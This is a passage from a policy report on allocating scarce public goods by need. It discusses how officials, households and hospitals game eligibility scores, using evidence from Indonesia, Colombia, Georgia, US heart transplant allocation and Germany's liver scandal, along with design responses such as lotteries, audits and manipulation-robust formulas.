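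### Evidence from Indonesia and the United States

In Indonesia, a small burden improved targeting. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) tested this in 400 villages, using a programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, families had to travel a few kilometres, queue and take an asset test, and lost about half a day's work. In the other half, officials listed likely candidates, interviewed them at home and automatically enrolled those who passed the same test.

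Beneficiaries in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than those in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive benefits. This was partly because people could apply even if officials had left them off the list. But the advantage remained in a simulation that gave everyone the test. Among households that passed, those that had chosen to apply were poorer than their assets suggested. Still, about 40% of the very poorest did not apply.

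Making the application harder by moving the registration site further away did not help, because applications fell about equally among rich and poor. The paper's model suggests that the burden of applying worked mainly because better-off families expected to fail the asset test, so even a small inconvenience was enough to keep them away.

In the US, where people already had to apply for disability benefits, Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied closures of the Social Security offices that help people file claims. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. If 50 of every 100 applicants had succeeded before the closures, 42 of 90 would succeed afterwards. Either the people who gave up were unusually likely to qualify, or good claims failed for lack of help. The losses were largest among people with moderately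 severe conditions and little education. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

The two results are compatible. Indonesia introduced a small burden where there had been none, and gave people whom officials had missed a chance to come forward. The US closures added to an existing burden, and the people who most needed help with the forms were probably the least able to manage without it. *Ordeal Mechanisms, Information, and the Cost-Effectiveness of Subsidies* (2018) reports an intermediate result from a trial of subsidised glasses in rural China, where an ordeal modestly improved targeting when there was no information campaign.

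### Rationed claims

Queuing wastes people's time, but if the same claimants keep coming back, an operator can make each claim reduce what they can claim later, which wastes nothing. Feeding America, a US network of food banks, gives each food bank a budget of artificial currency to bid for donated food. A food bank that overstates how much it wants cereal has less left to bid for vegetables. One that gets plenty of bread from local bakeries can save its currency for something else.

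A food bank's bids, like choices among flats, show which foods it wants most but not how badly its clients need food. The operator has to set budgets according to need, using facts it can check, such as local poverty figures.

Tokarski shows that the operator can generally make better use of such facts than even well-chosen budgets allow, by also adjusting which foods go to which group according to what each group values most relative to the others. He also suggests discounts on mixed bundles. Food banks with little support from local donors may want almost any food, and a discount would give them more of it for their currency, but some food would go to places that value it less than others do.

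### Which tool fits which good

How an operator can deter false claims depends largely on whether it can take the good back. A surgeon cannot reclaim a transplanted organ, so a review after the transplant, such as the review of exceptions for heart patients, can deter false claims only by penalising the hospital.

| Good | Suitable tool | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Donor organs | Checks before the award | Delays that harm urgent patients |
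| Public flats | Checks before the award, or random checks soon after it with a moderate penalty | Honest households that fail a check |
| Regular cash benefits | A small payment without checks, and more frequent checks on larger claims | Overpayment at the bottom and errors at the top |
| Disability benefits | Medical checks, with help to apply | Any extra burden on applicants |
| Aid where records are poor | A short application followed by an asset test | The poorest people who never apply |
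| Aid in close communities | Neighbours' reports that cannot help the person making them | Collusion and poor local knowledge |
| Regular deliveries of food | Budgets of artificial currency | Budgets that do not match need |

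## Building scores that are hard to manipulate

A check compares a claim with the facts at the time of the check. If a family hides its cow from an inspector, a more careful inspection may find it. If the family sells the cow a week before the inspection, the inspector will correctly record that it has none. Checks and penalties can therefore deter misreporting, such as hiding the cow, but only the design of the score can discourage proxy gaming, such as selling it.

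Before changing the score, an operator should find out whether people are misreporting what they own or actually changing it. In the Indonesian census experiment, the problem was misreporting. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the underreporting of televisions was 16% in the follow-up survey. Checking living rooms would catch most of these lies, so the operator could keep televisions in the score.

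### Publishing a rule and expecting a response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model of proxy gaming. It starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by how many books their parents own, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

In the model, the operator publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. A claimant with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and does so if acceptance is worth more than the lowest cost of securing it. The operator knows these costs and faces the problem of strategic classification, which is to find the rule that will classify the most people correctly, judged by their original features.

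With a single score, the problem can sometimes be solved by raising the bar. Suppose a benefit is worth 1 to everyone and each point of inflation costs 0.25, so nobody will inflate by four points or more. An operator that wants to accept everyone with a true score above 5 can set the bar at 9. Everyone above 5 can reach it for less than the benefit is worth, and nobody else will try. But a claimant with a true score of 6 has to waste 0.75 to get a benefit the operator meant her to have, and if she is too honest to inflate, she gets nothing. Hardt and colleagues' operator cares only about accuracy, so their model doesn't treat either problem as a flaw in the rule.

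Finding a good rule is harder when a score has many features. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for cases where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. For general cost functions, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is also intractable, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong. An operator therefore has a practical reason to use a few features whose costs of change it understands.

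### What inflation does to the housing example

A housing authority may be unable to raise the score it requires, because its scores stop at 9. Suppose it holds a lottery for the 20 flats among households that score 9, and each point of inflation costs a household a quarter of a flat's value. For a household with need 2, reaching 9 would cost 1.75 times a flat's value, so inflating its score is not worthwhile. For a household with need 6, it would cost 0.75 times a flat's value, which is worthwhile if its chance of getting a flat is at least 0.75.

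If m households with need 6 inflate their scores, everyone in the draw has a chance of 20/(20 + m). This falls to 0.75 when m is about 7. About 15 flats then go to households with need 9 and five to households with need 6, and the need met falls from 180 points to 165. The households that inflated their scores also spend effort worth about five flats, as much as they won.

Now suppose the authority gives every household that scores 9 a chance of 0.85 and every household that scores 6 a chance of 0.10. In a typical pool, this fills 17 + 3 = 20 flats. Inflating a score from 6 to 9 raises the chance by 0.75, which is equal to the effort it takes, so nobody gains by it. A household with need 2 would have to put in an effort of 1 for a chance of 0.10. The flats meet 17 × 9 + 3 × 6 = 171 points of need, and no household wastes effort on inflating its score. The neediest households also do better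 than under the strict cutoff, where competition from inflated scores had cut their chance to 0.75.

If each point of inflation cost at least a third of a flat's value, nobody would inflate and the strict cutoff would meet all 180 points. An operator should therefore look for features that are harder to change before turning to a lottery.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

Li and Qiu study when this kind of lottery is the best rule. In their model, n people compete for k identical items, each worth 1 to whoever gets it. Someone with a true score of θ can show a higher score s at a cost of

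η × (s − θ)

where η is the cost per point, 0.25 in the housing example. The planner wants the items to go to people with high true scores, but also cares about claimants' well-being, including the effort they spend on inflation.

To prevent all inflation, the planner must keep a person's chance of getting an item from rising by more than η for each point of true score. A strict cutoff violates this condition because the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. Li and Qiu prove that when there are many people and many items, as in public housing, the best rule randomises in a band around the cutoff. Within the band, a higher score improves the odds, but not enough to make inflation worthwhile. People just above the band may still inflate, though less than they would under a strict cutoff. Over any range of scores, the planner should either completely remove the incentive to inflate or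 rank people strictly and accept the wasted effort.

Li and Qiu randomise to spare claimants the effort of inflating their scores, although this makes targeting slightly worse. Their scores have no upper limit, so needier people can inflate too and stay ahead of their imitators, and strict ranking still selects the right people. In their setting, an operator that counted only the need it met, and ignored the burden on claimants, would have no reason to hold a lottery. In the housing example, the lottery also improves targeting, because a household with need 9 cannot raise its score above those of its imitators.

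The model also assumes that inflating a score is equally hard for everyone, and Li and Qiu leave open whether randomising is still best when some people find it easier. The housing example suggests that the gain from randomising can shrink a lot. If half of the households with need 6 found inflating half as hard, chances of 0.85 and 0.10 would no longer deter them. Changing the chances to 0.625 and 0.25 would deter them, but the flats would then meet only about 158 points of need, compared with 154 under a strict cutoff.

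### Who manipulated the scores in Colombia and Georgia

Evidence from Colombia suggests that local officials manipulated scores. In the 1990s the government introduced SISBEN, a proxy means test that gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Municipalities interviewed the families and processed their answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

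Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families had scores at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show no such gap.

Camacho and Conover also found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. About 97% of them had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Households are very unlikely to have arranged this themselves. The jump at 47 was also larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using the programme to win votes.

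The officials could enter false answers, so choosing possessions that are harder to sell would not have prevented the manipulation. Recalculating the scores would not have exposed it either. When Camacho and Conover did so, most scores matched the recorded answers, so the manipulation must have happened before the scores were calculated. An operator that relies on intermediaries needs to look for repeated answers and sudden jumps at the cutoff, and to revisit some households.

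In Georgia, households themselves responded to the cutoff. Their cash benefit falls in steps as their score rises, and they can ask for a new interview after a year. The monthly benefit drops by 10 lari per person at a score of 57,000 and by about 30 lari per person at 65,000. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, found no unusual pattern in the scores from first interviews. In the final scores, households bunched just below 65,000, but not below the smaller steps at 57,000 and 60,000. The share of households asking for a new interview jumped from about 10% just below 65,000 to about 30% just above it.

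At these later interviews, fewer households reported livestock, but land and housing quality had not changed. The records do not show whether households had sold their animals or hidden them. Some requests may have been honest, since a household just above a large step has the most to gain from correcting a real mistake. The households that responded to the step were somewhat poorer and more often rural than others with similar scores, so some of the extra money probably went to people in real need. Even so, McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation added at least 25% to the cost of benefits for the households they studied.

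Scores did not bunch at the smaller steps, which is a good argument for smoothing cutoffs. A small increase in benefit may not justify the time a new interview takes and some risk of a penalty. For a cash benefit, smoothing means reducing the payment gradually as the score rises. A flat can't be divided, so smoothing means gradually raising the chance of getting one, as in Li and Qiu's lottery. Anagnostides and colleagues note that people can still change the features behind smoother scores, such as the device that supports a heart patient.

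### Measuring how easily each feature changes

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a test in Nairobi of a method that accounts for how hard each behaviour is to change. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to use an app modelled on those that lenders use to score borrowers. In some weeks, the app only recorded how people used their phones. In others, it offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, so the researchers could measure how easily people changed it. Participants found texts easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages and calls easier than incoming ones. The variation in call length was harder to change than the average length.

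In the researchers' model, changing a behaviour by d takes ½cd² of effort, where c is large for behaviours that are hard to change. If the formula gives the behaviour a weight of β, the change adds βd to the person's score. The person's best choice is d = β/c, which adds β²/c. Halving the weight therefore halves the behaviour's useful contribution to the score but cuts the points gained by manipulation to a quarter, so reducing the weight of an easily changed behaviour can be better than dropping it.

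If c were the same for everyone, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The ranking goes wrong because some people manipulate more easily than others. Participants near the top of the range, at the 90th percentile, found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. The method allows for these differences and chooses the α and β that minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

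where y is what the operator wants to predict and x is the person's usual behaviour. A standard method leaves out β/c, so it assumes that people will not respond to the formula.

That assumption can lead to very large errors. In one of the researchers' simulations, a standard formula had an average squared error of 0.25 on past data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The robust formula did worse on past data, with an error of 7.27, but its error in use was only 6.86. An operator that chose by accuracy on past data would have picked the wrong formula. Retraining the standard formula on manipulated data did not solve the problem.

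In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some saw the formula and others saw only the characteristic. To predict income, the standard formula used outgoing calls, outgoing texts, and incoming texts. The robust formula kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to change.

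| Formula | Average error in payments, all characteristics |
|---|---|
| Standard, secret | $3.78 |
| Standard, published | $4.64 |
| Robust, published | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula increased the error by 23%, while publishing the robust one increased it by only 9.3%. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the two published formulas was small enough to be due to chance.

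The experiment is better evidence for the method than for using phone data to assess need. Before any manipulation, the main phone behaviours explained less than 3% of the variation in income. The income challenge also rewarded people for seeming rich, not poor as an aid programme would. Poverty may be harder to fake with a phone, since participants responded less when the app charged them for a behaviour than when it paid them.

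Dropping easily changed features is simpler, and makes sense when a feature adds little information or when an operator cannot estimate how easily people can change it. But Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that dropping features sometimes removed so much information that predictions got worse. Adding features can also make targeting worse. Niehaus and others, cited in Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 paper, found that this can happen when officials are corrupt, because using more indicators of poverty makes eligibility harder to verify.

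An operator who can't afford an experiment can ask people who know the claimants how hard it would be for claimants to change each feature. The Kenyan researchers asked 171 people, including staff at the research centre and online workers. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations where people manipulated their features, using the guesses made the income formula considerably more accurate, but had almost no effect on the accuracy of a formula for predicting intelligence.

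### Should the formula be secret?

There is meaningful evidence for keeping a score's formula secret. The jump in Colombia appeared after officials received the formula. In Kenya, participants who saw the formula changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in 75% of the researchers' estimates, compared with 39% for those who did not. Uncertainty about the formula can also discourage cautious people from trying to manipulate the score. Hardt and colleagues accept that in some cases a score may work well only if it stays secret.

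But secrecy is hard to maintain, because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to learn how an African lender's app approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day. In Colombia, officials already had the computer program that calculated the scores, so they could probably have found the formula by trial and error even if it had been hidden from the public.

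Secrecy also puts honest claimants at a disadvantage. A family that does not know its score depends on the number of rooms has no reason to check whether the form lists three rooms instead of one. Families with a well-informed caseworker or relative will learn what matters, and others will have to guess. In Kenya, among participants who had not seen the formula, 21% of the estimates showed a statistically significant change in the wrong direction. Those participants lost part of a small reward, but a household that guessed wrong could lose a flat.

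To hold the operator to its objective, the public also needs to know what a score rewards. A housing authority with a secret formula could add a term for likely arrears without anyone outside noticing. Researchers discovered the bias in the hospital software only because they had unusual access to its inputs and label. In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

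When an operator allocates a public good by need, these drawbacks make publication the better default. The roughly 9% increase in error in Kenya came from a single experiment with small rewards, so each operator should estimate its own. A large increase would mean the score relies too much on things people can easily change, and would be a reason to redesign it. The operator can still keep secret which claims it will check, because honest claimants don't need to know this to understand or challenge their scores.

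People must also be able to understand what the operator publishes. The appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that people in focus groups struggled with decimals and complicated calculations. The researchers therefore limited each formula to three behaviours and used phrases such as "3 Ksh per 10 text messages sent". The need for simplicity limits how well an operator can protect a published score, since some of the features that are hardest to manipulate, such as the variation in someone's call lengths, are also hard to explain.

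### When a changed feature is a real improvement

Some efforts to raise a score also serve its purpose. A student who studies for an exam gets a higher mark and learns something, while a parent who buys books that nobody reads only raises the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, prove that if any reasonable rule can steer people towards real improvement, a simple linear one can too. An operator may therefore need nothing more complicated than a published list of points.

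When a change raises someone's need-based score, the operator has to ask whether it also raised their need under the written definition. A patient who stops smoking may live longer with new lungs. If need means benefit, the patient's need has increased and the higher score is correct. If need means urgency, quitting is no reason to move the patient up the list. A person who finally gets a diagnosis is no sicker than the day before, but an operator should still encourage this because the score now reflects an illness the records had missed.

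People can also raise their scores by making their own lives worse. If a housing authority gives extra points for staying in a shelter, a family sleeping on a relative's sofa may move into a shelter to get them. An inspector will find that everything on the form is true, because the family's need has really increased, but the rule has caused the hardship it was supposed to relieve. The authority can avoid this by giving the same points to families in shelters and families on relatives' sofas when both would otherwise be homeless.

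## Dealing with hospitals that act for their patients: organ allocation

A family decides for itself whether to move into a shelter to gain points, but a heart patient's doctor chooses the treatment and reports it to the body that ranks the waiting list for donor hearts. The doctor's duty is to that patient, not to patients at other hospitals. US heart allocation since 2018 is a well-documented case of what happens when a score depends on an intermediary's decisions.

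### Six statuses based largely on treatment

In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) began ranking adults who need a heart by six statuses.

| Status | Typical patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs |
| 2 | On a balloon pump or another temporary pump, or with an implanted pump that is failing |
| 3 | On high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, or with complications from an implanted pump |
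| 4 | Stable with an implanted pump, or born with a heart defect |
| 5 | Also waiting for another organ |
| 6 | Everyone else on the active list |

The earlier system had three tiers, and the top one grouped patients with very different risks of death. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that waiting-list mortality in that tier ranged from 4.8% for patients with an infected implanted pump to 35.7% for patients on ECMO.

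Treatment is a natural proxy for urgency, because doctors tend to reserve the riskiest machines for the sickest patients. OPTN's heart committee also considered a score that would predict each patient's risk of death, like those the US already had for livers and lungs. It dropped the idea because a score would take too long to develop and the devices were changing too quickly to model.

The 2018 rules require evidence of illness as well as a device. To qualify with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working, a patient needs measurements beyond fixed limits. But there are no standard criteria for when to start each treatment. A doctor could treat the same patient in shock with drugs, a temporary pump or an implanted pump, which could lead to status 3, 2 or 4 respectively.

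### More balloon pumps

A balloon pump sits in the body's main artery and inflates and deflates in time with the heartbeat. After the new rules gave status 2 to patients with a balloon pump, the share of heart recipients who had one rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The share with an implanted pump, who were now usually given status 4, fell from 41.8% to 21.2%.

Some of this would have happened even if no doctor had changed a treatment, because when patients with balloon pumps get hearts first, more recipients will have balloon pumps. Patients' treatment when they joined the list is therefore a better test. Golbus, Ahn and colleagues found, in *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*, that about 5% of new candidates had a balloon pump before the change and 14% afterwards. James and Smith describe a study by Parker and colleagues in which hospitals listed more patients on ECMO and balloon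 pumps and fewer on drugs. The patients' characteristics alone did not explain the new distribution of statuses. A forecast that assumed doctors would keep treating patients as before would have predicted too few high-priority listings.

Critics suspected that doctors were fitting pumps to patients who would have managed on drugs. But the doctors may have been advocating for very sick patients, using a treatment that the rules now recognised as important.

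Several findings fit the second reading. In one study that James and Smith cite, far more recipients had balloon pumps after the change, but their characteristics were similar to those of earlier recipients with pumps. In another, patients with balloon pumps who did not get a heart were more likely than before to leave the list because they had deteriorated, which suggests that they really were seriously ill. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that among high-urgency patients not on ECMO, the share who died or deteriorated while waiting fell from 19% to 7%, and three-year survival after transplant barely changed.

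The drop in deaths could have more than one explanation, though. The typical wait also fell, from 71 days to 19, so patients had less time to deteriorate. Moving healthier patients into the high-urgency group would also lower that group's death rate.

On the other side, James and Smith cite work by Hanff and colleagues in which status 2 patients with balloon pumps died or deteriorated at about the same rate as status 3 patients on high-dose drugs. OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* adds that patients with balloon pumps made up nearly 45% of new status 2 listings, and that their death rates were inconsistent with those of other status 2 patients. The similar rates in Hanff's study suggest that having a balloon pump was a poor guide to who was most likely to die while waiting, which is what the statuses are supposed to measure. But because a pump can keep a patient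 alive, those rates do not prove that the two groups started out equally ill or that any doctor acted in bad faith.

Proxy gaming can happen without bad faith. Suppose two hospitals each have a patient who is doing equally well on drugs. If one hospital fits a balloon pump, its patient moves ahead of the other. If both do, neither patient gains, and both face the risk of bleeding and of poor blood flow to the abdominal organs. But a doctor who declines to fit a pump when the other hospital fits one leaves her own patient behind.

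### Exceptions that take effect before anyone reviews them

A hospital can also ask for a higher status than the criteria allow. OPTN's *Guidance and Policy Addressing Adult Heart Allocation* describes these exception requests as being for patients who don't meet the requirements but whose doctors believe their risk of death and potential benefit are similar to those of patients who do. The 2018 reform was meant to make such requests rarer, but Golbus and colleagues found that the share of transplants under an exception rose from 10.0% to 32.3%.

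The patient gets the requested status as soon as the hospital applies. The application takes a median of three days to reach a regional review board, whose members may then take a week to vote. If they refuse, the hospital can appeal, and the patient keeps the higher status in the meantime.

*High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens during those first few days. Hospitals requested exceptions for 8,269 candidates between October 2018 and the end of 2023, and boards approved 96.9% of the requests. By the time the board received the request, 25.2% of the candidates already had a new heart. Boards later denied the requests of 115 of these recipients, and any of 7,381 other candidates could have received one of those hearts instead.

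The final version, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), extends the data to May 2025. The approval rate is the same, but the share transplanted before the board received the application is slightly higher, at 26.1% of 11,508 candidates. The number who received hearts on requests that boards later denied rises to 174. Of the 86 who had status 2 at the time, half would otherwise have had status 4.

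The researchers could trace the offers for 163 of the 174 hearts. For those hearts, 11,374 other candidates were passed over, meaning they ranked between the recipients' actual and proper places. Each heart could have gone to only one of them, so at most 163 people missed a heart. That harm is real, but much smaller than if all 11,374 had missed one. Within six weeks, 1.4% of those passed over had died or become too ill for a transplant, and 34% had received another heart.

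The 96.9% approval rate is harder to interpret, since it could mean that nearly all requests are sound or that boards seldom refuse even unsound ones. Under OPTN's rules, the heart committee hears about hospitals that transplant patients on denied requests and may refer them for discipline. Ahn and colleagues found no public record of whether any of the 174 cases had consequences.

### Were the exceptions justified?

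In *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) followed 17,116 candidates and concluded that high-priority exceptions were appropriately placed. The table gives each group's rate of death or removal for deterioration as a multiple of the rate in status 6.

| Status | Met the standard criteria | Had an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
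| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Patients with a status 2 exception were at less risk than others in status 2, but at about three times the risk of those who met the criteria for status 3. On average, then, status 2 was the right place for them. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were at greater risk than patients without them, so their doctors had good reason to request them.

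Average risk can hide wide variation among patients. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, estimated each patient's risk of dying on the waitlist, on a scale that runs to 50. In status 1, 33% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of those who met the criteria. In status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. Most exceptions in the top two statuses therefore went to high-risk patients, but a large minority went to patients who seemed to be at much lower risk.

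Some of that minority may have had a good case for priority on grounds other than urgency. A very large patient, or one whose immune system would reject most donors' hearts, may wait a long time for a suitable one without being in immediate danger. Patients with blood type O face a similar disadvantage. The statuses mainly measure urgency, so doctors who want to compensate for a patient's poor odds of a match have to argue that the patient's need is urgent. A composite score like the one for lungs can give separate points for being hard to match, which would remove one honest reason for requesting exceptions.

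### Requiring proof that drugs have failed

OPTN's first repair was to make the balloon pump harder to use as a route to status 2. Since 17 September 2025, a hospital has normally had to show that drugs failed to stabilise the patient before it turned to a pump. In the week before the pump, all of these measurements must fall within a single 24-hour period:

- systolic blood pressure below 90
- cardiac index (blood flow adjusted for body size) below 2.0 litres per minute per square metre for a patient on the drugs, or below 1.8 for one who is not
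- pressure in the small vessels of the lungs above 15

The patient must also have been receiving a specified dose of the drugs, or have developed a dangerous heart rhythm when given them. Separate criteria cover emergencies in which doctors could not take the measurements. To keep a patient at status 2 beyond 14 days, the hospital must generally show that it tried and failed to take the patient off the pump while continuing the drugs.

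The same rule covers other temporary pumps that surgeons thread through a blood vessel, which hospitals might otherwise have switched to. But doctors also choose drug doses, so the rule makes proxy gaming harder without ruling it out. The rule may also push hospitals to request more exceptions. In the minutes of its heart committee's September meeting, OPTN (2025) predicts that these requests will rise at first as hospitals adapt.

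OPTN's board had approved the rule in December 2023, but federal review of the new data forms delayed it for 21 months. If an operator expects hospitals to respond to a rule within weeks, it needs a faster way to correct the rule.

### Reviewing exceptions beforehand

Reviewing requests before the upgrade would prevent patients from getting transplants through requests that boards later deny. The usual worry is that patients will die while the board deliberates. Ahn and colleagues found that only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant while their application was pending. But those patients already had the higher status, and a quarter of them got hearts, so some might have died if they had waited at a lower status.

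Liver allocation provides a more direct test. In May 2019 OPTN created a national board that reviews requests for liver exceptions before they are granted. Ahn and colleagues cite a two-year evaluation in which decisions became faster and approvals less common, with no effect on deaths among people waiting. Heart patients can deteriorate more quickly, so a heart board might need to decide urgent cases within hours.

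Workload is the practical obstacle. According to OPTN's minutes, heart review boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, most of them for exceptions. The committee discussed letting clear-cut cases skip the board and writing the standards for evidence into policy. As a simpler interim step, Fatma and colleagues suggest ranking patients who meet the criteria for a status ahead of those who hold it by exception. An exception would still place a patient above those in the next, less urgent status.

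### A score that depends less on treatment

Fatma and colleagues used the US Candidate Risk Score (US-CRS), which predicts the risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, mainly from blood tests of heart, liver and kidney function. Its developers tested 46 possible predictors, including blood pressure inside the heart and lungs, and kept a handful.

The score ignores balloon pumps and other temporary pumps threaded through a blood vessel, so fitting one earns no points directly. It still depends partly on treatment, because it counts ECMO, temporary pumps that need surgery, and long-term implanted pumps, but a hospital would have to take a much bigger step to gain from those.

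The score's main limitation is its accuracy. Fatma and colleagues compared pairs of patients in statuses 1 and 2 in which one died while waiting and the other did not. The score gave the higher risk to the patient who died 72% of the time among patients who met the criteria and 68% of the time among those with exceptions, a difference that could be due to chance. In statuses 3 and 4 it was right more than 80% of the time. The score is therefore least accurate for the patients who receive most of the hearts. Fatma and colleagues recommend showing it to review boards as extra evidence but not letting it decide the case.

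Anagnostides and colleagues also recommend randomised audits, with a penalty when a hospital cannot justify a device on clinical grounds. For the same penalty, audits must be more frequent than in public housing, because nobody can take back a transplanted heart. Suppose a hospital values a heart for its patient at 1 and the penalty at L. It gains from an unjustified device unless the chance of an audit is at least 1/L. If L is 4, auditors must examine a quarter of cases, compared with a fifth if they could also reclaim the heart. If they recognise only half of the unjustified devices they examine, because a doctor can often defend the decision, they must examine half of all cases.

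### Falsified data in Germany

Blood tests are harder to change than a choice of pump, but a hospital can still report them falsely. In Germany, livers went to patients with the highest scores on a formula that used three blood values to estimate the risk of death. Dialysis raised the score because it indicated kidney failure. In 2012 it emerged that doctors in Göttingen had reported dialysis that never took place, which moved their patients up the list. Auditors then found manipulation at several other liver centres.

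This was misreporting, so checking records could expose it. Germany made several changes:

- Doctors from different disciplines, including one from outside the transplant team, must jointly decide whom to list.
- Auditors inspect every transplant programme at least once every three years, whether or not they suspect anything, and can arrive unannounced.
- Since 2013, deliberately falsifying a patient's data has been a crime, with a penalty of up to two years in prison.

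The new offence filled a gap. Prosecutors had charged a Göttingen surgeon with attempted homicide, on the theory that he had endangered the patients he pushed down the list. A court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in 2017. Proving that an entry was false is much easier than proving that it endangered another particular patient.

The scandal may also have reduced the supply of organs, because people who think doctors cheat have less reason to donate. Germany had 1,200 deceased donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013. The number had begun to fall before the news broke, so the scandal cannot explain the whole decline.

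### How ratings affect which hearts hospitals accept

Hospitals also influence allocation by refusing organs. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients rates every US transplant hospital on a five-tier scale twice a year and publishes the ratings. They cover whether patients survive on the waiting list, how quickly they get transplants, and whether the new organ still works a year later. Anagnostides and colleagues note that a hospital with a poor rating can lose its contracts with insurers or even its certification.

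Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of surviving the next year without a transplant and an 80% chance with a heart from an older donor. Accepting is better for the patient if no other offer is likely. But about 92% of the recipients White and colleagues studied survived their first year, so this transplant could lower the hospital's average survival rate. The registry adjusts for difficult cases, and refusing too many hearts worsens the hospital's results on the other two measures. The hospital has a reason to refuse only if these two safeguards are too weak. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that they are, but do not show it.

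Their evidence on timing is suggestive. Reporting periods end in April and October, and a hospital worried about its rating might put off risky operations until a new period begins. Using data from 2010 to 2024, they found a small but statistically significant rise in heart transplants and accepted offers in May, and they found no clear medical explanation for it.

Large hospitals can be choosier because they receive far more offers. Small hospitals accept hearts at a rate nearly 50% higher, and more of their patients die waiting. Hospitals also get no credit under a one-year measure for the years a heart lasts after that, much as the UK liver score did not count survival beyond five years.

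### Offers that skip the list

Every refusal takes time, and the organ deteriorates in the meantime. In the US, regional organ procurement organisations collect organs from deceased donors and offer them to patients in order of priority. If an organisation judges that it might lose the organ, it can make an out-of-sequence offer, which goes straight to a hospital of its choice or to several at once.

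Out-of-sequence offers were once rare, at around 1% of allocations. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the rate for kidneys rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, and that the rate for all organs reached 20% in 2024. Hearts were less affected, though their rate was also rising. In 2021 federal regulators began monitoring procurement organisations more closely for wasted organs, and skipping the list places an organ quickly and saves staff a great deal of work. But the number of discarded organs rose over the same period, which casts doubt on the claim that out-of-sequence offers were necessary to prevent waste. The patients who benefited from these offers tended to be wealthier.

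After federal scrutiny began in 2025, the rate fell to 9% by early 2026. Such a large and rapid fall suggests that many of the earlier offers were made by choice. But the remaining 9% may not all be justified, and some organs may have gone to waste because staff became afraid to skip the list. Regulators should therefore track discarded organs alongside the rate.

Anagnostides and colleagues would replace the organisations' discretion with a fixed trigger, such as the number of hours an organ has gone without blood flow, combined with other conditions. Once the trigger was met, the offer would go to every hospital within a set distance. This would still save time, but staff could no longer favour hospitals they liked dealing with.

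### Heart policy in late 2026

Out-of-sequence offers also delayed reform of the heart statuses. In July 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN told it to pause its work on a composite score for hearts, mainly so that it could deal with these offers first. At a meeting that month, several members of OPTN's heart committee were deeply concerned about the safety of patients waiting for hearts (OPTN, 2025). In September, the committee's chair expected the pause to last months, perhaps up to a year. In the meantime, the committee decided to work on reforming exceptions and collecting better data about groups that the statuses describe poorly, such as people born with heart defects.

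In February 2026, a working group had drafted proposals on out-of-sequence offers and was considering the agency's comments (OPTN, 2026). The six statuses were still in force in October 2026, when Fatma and colleagues published their study. They described a composite score as something for a future system.

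## Testing a language model before it assesses need

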